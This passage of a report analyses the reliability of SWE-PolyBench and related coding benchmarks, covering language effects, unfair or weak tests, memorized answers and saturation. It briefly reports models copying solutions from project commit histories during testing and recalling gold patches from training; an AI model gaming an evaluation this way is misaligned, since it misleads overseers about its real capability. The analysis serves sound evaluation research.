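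SWE-Nexus reverses the order of Python and Java. Java has the higher pass rate in all 36 combinations of model and agent, so the result isn't peculiar to one model. However, every combination attempted the same tasks, and one project supplies 27% of the Java tasks while another supplies 36% of the Python tasks. Yu and colleagues warn that their results are statistically dependent for this reason. Agents in this benchmark also restore missing functions instead of diagnosing a reported fault, which may suit some languages better.

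The ranking of languages can also depend on the measure. *LoLBench* (2026), which asks agents to build large features in big software systems, tested 28 agents. The best one fully solved 32.0% of the Python tasks, while no agent solved any TypeScript task. But agents passed a larger share of the fail-to-pass tests in C and C++ (48.5%) and Rust (46.3%) than in Python (31.7%).

SWE-bench's multilingual leaderboard can't settle the question because it has no Python tasks and combines JavaScript and TypeScript into one group.

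Java ranks last in APEX-SWE but first in SWE-Nexus. If the programming language largely determined how well agents perform, languages should rank similarly across these benchmarks. The choice of projects and the kind of task must therefore matter a great deal, though the results don't rule out a smaller advantage for Python.

### How to separate language from repository

The easiest test would reuse existing runs. Researchers could fit a statistical model that estimates an effect for each language and an effect for each project, then check whether the language effect survives when they leave out one project at a time. This requires results for individual tasks, which the SWE-PolyBench leaderboard lacks for its April 2025 entries. A public table for *Multi-SWE-bench* has such results for 82 combinations of agent and model on 2,078 tasks in eight languages. But only a third of its cells contain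 a result, so the analysis would have to account for agents that attempted only some languages.

A new benchmark could also take fewer tasks from more projects. If *ρ* is 0.05, then 100 JavaScript tasks from 100 different projects would give a more precise estimate than SWE-PolyBench's 1,017 tasks from four. This would take more work to set up, because each project needs its own environment. The tasks would also still differ somewhat between languages, since developers tend to use different languages for different kinds of software.

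The most direct experiment would keep the software the same and change only the language. Some projects, such as libraries for exchanging data, already have matching versions in several languages. Researchers could put the same fault into each version, give the agent the same description of it, and check the repairs with the same inputs and expected outputs. The same fault in two languages would form a pair of tasks. If the agent solved exactly one of the two tasks in a fifth of pairs, 300 pairs would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about seven points, well below Aider-PB's 11.5-point gap between Python and JavaScript. The pairs would have to come from many projects to avoid the clustering problem.

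The comparison is even simpler for TypeScript and JavaScript, because TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with added descriptions of data types. In many projects, a tool can remove these descriptions and leave a working JavaScript program with the same files and functions. Comparing an agent's results on both versions would show whether the types help or hinder it. A comparison with Python would require translating the code, and an agent might find translated code harder only because it looks less natural.

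Researchers could then repeat the matched tasks while telling the agent which files to edit. If Python's lead disappeared, it would have come from finding the right code. If it remained, they could run the agent with and without access to the project's tests to see how much of the remaining gap comes from feedback during the repair.

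## How far can a SWE-PolyBench score be trusted?

A SWE-PolyBench pass rate can be too low, because some issues are too vague to solve and some tests reject good patches. It can also be too high, because some tests accept bad patches and a model may have seen the answers in training. Rashid and colleagues discuss these problems but measure none of them, so most of the evidence about them comes from other benchmarks in the SWE-bench family.

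### Vague issues

No human checked whether each issue in the full set contains enough information to solve it. Rashid and colleagues argue that real issues also vary in quality and that agents should be able to cope with that variation.

When an issue is merely badly written, an agent can read the code to work out what the user meant. Reading the code helps less when the issue leaves a real choice open. Suppose a user requests that a command-line tool "deal better with missing settings files". The tool could stop with an error, create a new file or continue with default settings. A developer could ask the maintainers which they want, but the agent can't, and the hidden tests may accept only the original developer's choice.

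The original SWE-bench is the closest comparison because it used nearly the same collection method without human review. OpenAI's reviewers flagged 38.3% of the SWE-bench tasks they sampled for vague descriptions. SWE-PolyBench draws on other projects, so its share of vague tasks could be quite different. PolyBench Verified, which Amazon has corrected since its release, should contain fewer of them.

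### Tests that reject good patches

Even human review leaves many unfair tests in place. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or issue descriptions of 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

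- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demand details of the solution that the issue doesn't specify.
- In 18.8%, they check for additional behaviour that the issue doesn't describe.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous flaws.

In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. This name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In a SymPy task, the developer's pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one.

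OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it chose tasks that a strong model struggled with, so that rate doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole or to SWE-PolyBench. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited. The same kinds of flaw apply to SWE-PolyBench, because it also grades agents with tests that developers wrote for their own solutions. Its filter for tested new files wouldn't have caught the Pylint task, where the missing function belongs in an existing file.

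SWE-bench Pro is a closer match in languages, with 731 public tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Its builders added explicit requirements and interface specifications, which SWE-PolyBench lacks. According to *SWE-rebench V2*, these additions reduce failures caused by names that an agent can't guess. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* still estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

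SWE-PolyBench could have a lower share of broken tasks than SWE-bench Pro because its changes are smaller. The average SWE-bench Pro solution changes 107 lines in four files, while more than half of the SWE-PolyBench tasks change a single file. Larger changes leave more unspecified details for the tests to check. But SWE-PolyBench's full set had less checking, so a share near 30% would not be surprising.

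Unsolvable tasks limit the highest possible pass rate. If a share *u* of the tasks is unsolvable, an agent with a pass rate of *q* solves *q*/(1 − *u*) of the solvable tasks. The table shows this adjusted rate for Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under several assumed values of *u*.

| Assumed share of unsolvable tasks | Highest possible pass rate | Aider-PB's pass rate on the solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
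| 0% | 100% | 14.1% |
| 15% | 85% | 16.6% |
| 30% | 70% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 28.2% |

The correction multiplies every agent's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. Comparisons between groups of tasks are less reliable. One language may have more unsolvable tasks than another, and Rashid and colleagues warn that tasks that change many files may have more specific tests.

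### Tests that accept bad patches

Developers write tests to check their own fix, so the tests may not cover inputs on which a different patch fails. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tried to measure this problem on SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 write more tests. The model first wrote tests that run more of the code around the gold patch. It then altered the gold patch to introduce subtle faults that the existing tests missed, and wrote new tests to catch them.

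The researchers collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The best agent fell from first place to fifth, with its pass rate dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%. Weak tests can therefore change the ranking of agents as well as their scores.

The true share of bad patches is uncertain. UTBoost, an earlier project that also generated new tests, rejected only 105 of the same patches, or about 1%. Yu and colleagues found that their own tests were too strict in 53 tasks. They corrected those tests by hand, but excluding those tasks entirely lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%.

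Even their main example is open to dispute. It involves a Django issue about changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agent patches that skip this step fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. OpenAI's reviewers might have objected to this test because it checks behaviour that the issue doesn't describe.

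The researchers also applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which gives results by language.

| Language | Tasks | Tasks in which the new tests rejected at least one passing patch |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 65 | 49 (75%) |
| Go | 48 | 30 (63%) |
| JavaScript | 26 | 16 (62%) |
| TypeScript | 11 | 2 (18%) |

These percentages count tasks, not patches, so they don't mean 75% of successful Python patches were wrong. TypeScript's tests may look stronger only by chance, since the 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 11 tasks is about 5% to 48%. The sample has no Java tasks. The table therefore can't be used to correct SWE-PolyBench's scores by language.

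Agents find SWE-bench Pro much harder than SWE-bench Verified, but the new tests lowered their pass rates by a similar amount on both (16.5 and 14.6 percentage points). The same pattern probably applies to SWE-PolyBench, so a low pass rate on it is not evidence that its tests are thorough.

### Have models seen the answers?

The benchmark excludes SWE-bench's repositories, but models may still have trained on SWE-PolyBench's own tasks, which come from public projects. The dataset on Hugging Face also puts each issue in the same row as its gold patch.

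Models may be more likely to have been trained on SWE-PolyBench's projects because these have permissive licences, so companies can easily include their code in training data. SWE-bench Pro uses projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Companies may be more reluctant to train on such code.

OpenAI found signs of exposure to SWE-bench Verified in all three models it tested: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It had GPT-5 question each model over 15 turns. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the gold patch, including the line numbers. Using the same method on SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

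*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used human experts to test whether models had memorized SWE-bench Verified. The experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it the repository, and judged whether it recalled anything it hadn't been told. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled specific content from the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

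The researchers then disguised the repositories to see how much familiarity with them helps. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote code near the fix. Django's class `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The programs still behaved the same, and the researchers graded the patches with the original tests.

| Model | Original pass rate | Only names changed | Full disguise |
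|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | Not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Changing the names caused most of the drop in the other three models, while rewording the issues lowered pass rates by at most two points. This suggests that the models benefit more from knowing the project than from remembering the wording of an issue. Knowing a project is partly a real skill, since a developer who has used Django for years also works faster in it. The new names may also be less informative than the old ones.

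To check whether the disguise makes tasks harder, the researchers tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.3%) with the disguise and the same number without it. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the same relative loss as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks. The token counts are more persuasive, since the disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's input by 255% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 22% on the new tasks.

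Familiarity could help agents on SWE-PolyBench too, but these numbers don't measure by how much. Results don't always transfer between the two benchmarks, even within Python. In *The Recall Trap*, a change to a search tool's settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate by 7.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on SWE-PolyBench's Python tasks (−1.3 points).

Rashid and colleagues report no memorization test. They suggest future work could use testset slot guessing, which hides part of a test item and asks the model to fill it in. The piece-by-piece recall test would also work. Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training wouldn't work for current models, because every SWE-PolyBench task dates from April 2025 or earlier.

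An easier way to check for memorization is to compare successful patches with the gold patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond issue solving, reports that tests written by agents typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the developers' tests. Leaderboard entrants upload their patches to Amazon, so anyone could run a similar comparison on SWE-PolyBench. Short fixes would need care, since two programmers can easily write the same line independently. *SWE Atlas* also notes that Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual for memorized tasks when it released Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas* doesn't list SWE-PolyBench among them.

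Agents can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. SWE-PolyBench's containers start from an old version of each project, but the paper doesn't mention whether they still contain later commits or whether agents had internet access, so both are worth checking when running a new agent.

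### Errors in the task-type labels

Rashid and colleagues used a model to label each task's type, and they report no comparison with human labels. If the model mislabelled just 2% of the bug fixes as refactoring, about 31 of the 62 tasks in the smallest group, refactoring, would be bug fixes.

If the labeling errors are random, they make the task types look more alike. Agentless-PB's weakness on feature requests may therefore be greater than it appears, and the near ties for the other two agents may hide real differences. But the model saw each gold patch when it assigned the labels, so it may have tended to call large changes features and small ones bug fixes. The results by task type would then partly repeat the results by size of change. The labels also affect PB500, because the researchers used them to select its tasks.

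Checking the model's labels would take little work. If people labelled 200 random tasks and agreed with the model on 90%, the standard error of that rate would be about two percentage points. They could also review all 62 refactoring tasks. For *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues similarly checked the model that judged whether an altered patch still behaved like the original. The model agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 cases.

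### Code quality

Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't cover style rules, maintainability or security flaws, so a patch with these problems still counts as a solution if it passes the tests. For example, an agent might repair a website's search page by inserting the visitor's text directly into a database command. Tests that search for ordinary words would pass, but an attacker could type text that deletes the database. Another agent might copy a long function to change one line, which leaves the maintainers with two versions to keep up to date.

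The localization scores don't catch these faults because they don't measure what an edit contains. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence about how much review an agent's code needs before it is merged. The benchmark also leaves out work such as deployment and integration testing, which checks whether separate parts of a system work together.

### What happens when scores approach 100%

As agents improve, SWE-PolyBench could lose its ability to distinguish the best ones, as SWE-bench Verified has. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests language models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. First and third place differ by four tasks out of 500, or 0.8 points, which is about the standard error at this level. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because the scores can't separate the top ones.

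Models can pass flawed tasks, so such high scores don't mean that the tasks were sound. OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed tasks, but Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. A model can sometimes guess an unstated name from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have memorized the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

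OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some were probably easy to pass because their tests check too little. As scores rise, further gains depend more on how a model handles flawed tasks and less on whether it can solve ordinary programming problems.

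The published SWE-PolyBench scores are much lower, but most are from 2025, so they don't show how close current agents are to the limit. The limit on the full set would also be hard to recognise, because nobody knows how many of its tasks are solvable. If scores stalled at 75%, the remaining tasks might be too hard for the models, or they might be broken. A slowdown isn't a reliable sign that agents have reached the limit either. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 audit, then reached 97% by September.

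Saturation would also make comparisons between languages less meaningful. Once agents solve nearly every sound task, the remaining differences in score would depend mostly on how many flawed tasks each language has. With only four to six repositories per language, one project with unusually strict tests could give its language the lowest score.

Some benchmarks add recent issues over time, and *SWE-rebench V2* names SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench as examples. New tasks reduce the risk of leakage and can replace those that every agent solves. Doing the same for SWE-PolyBench would take a lot of work, because its researchers configured the environments by hand.
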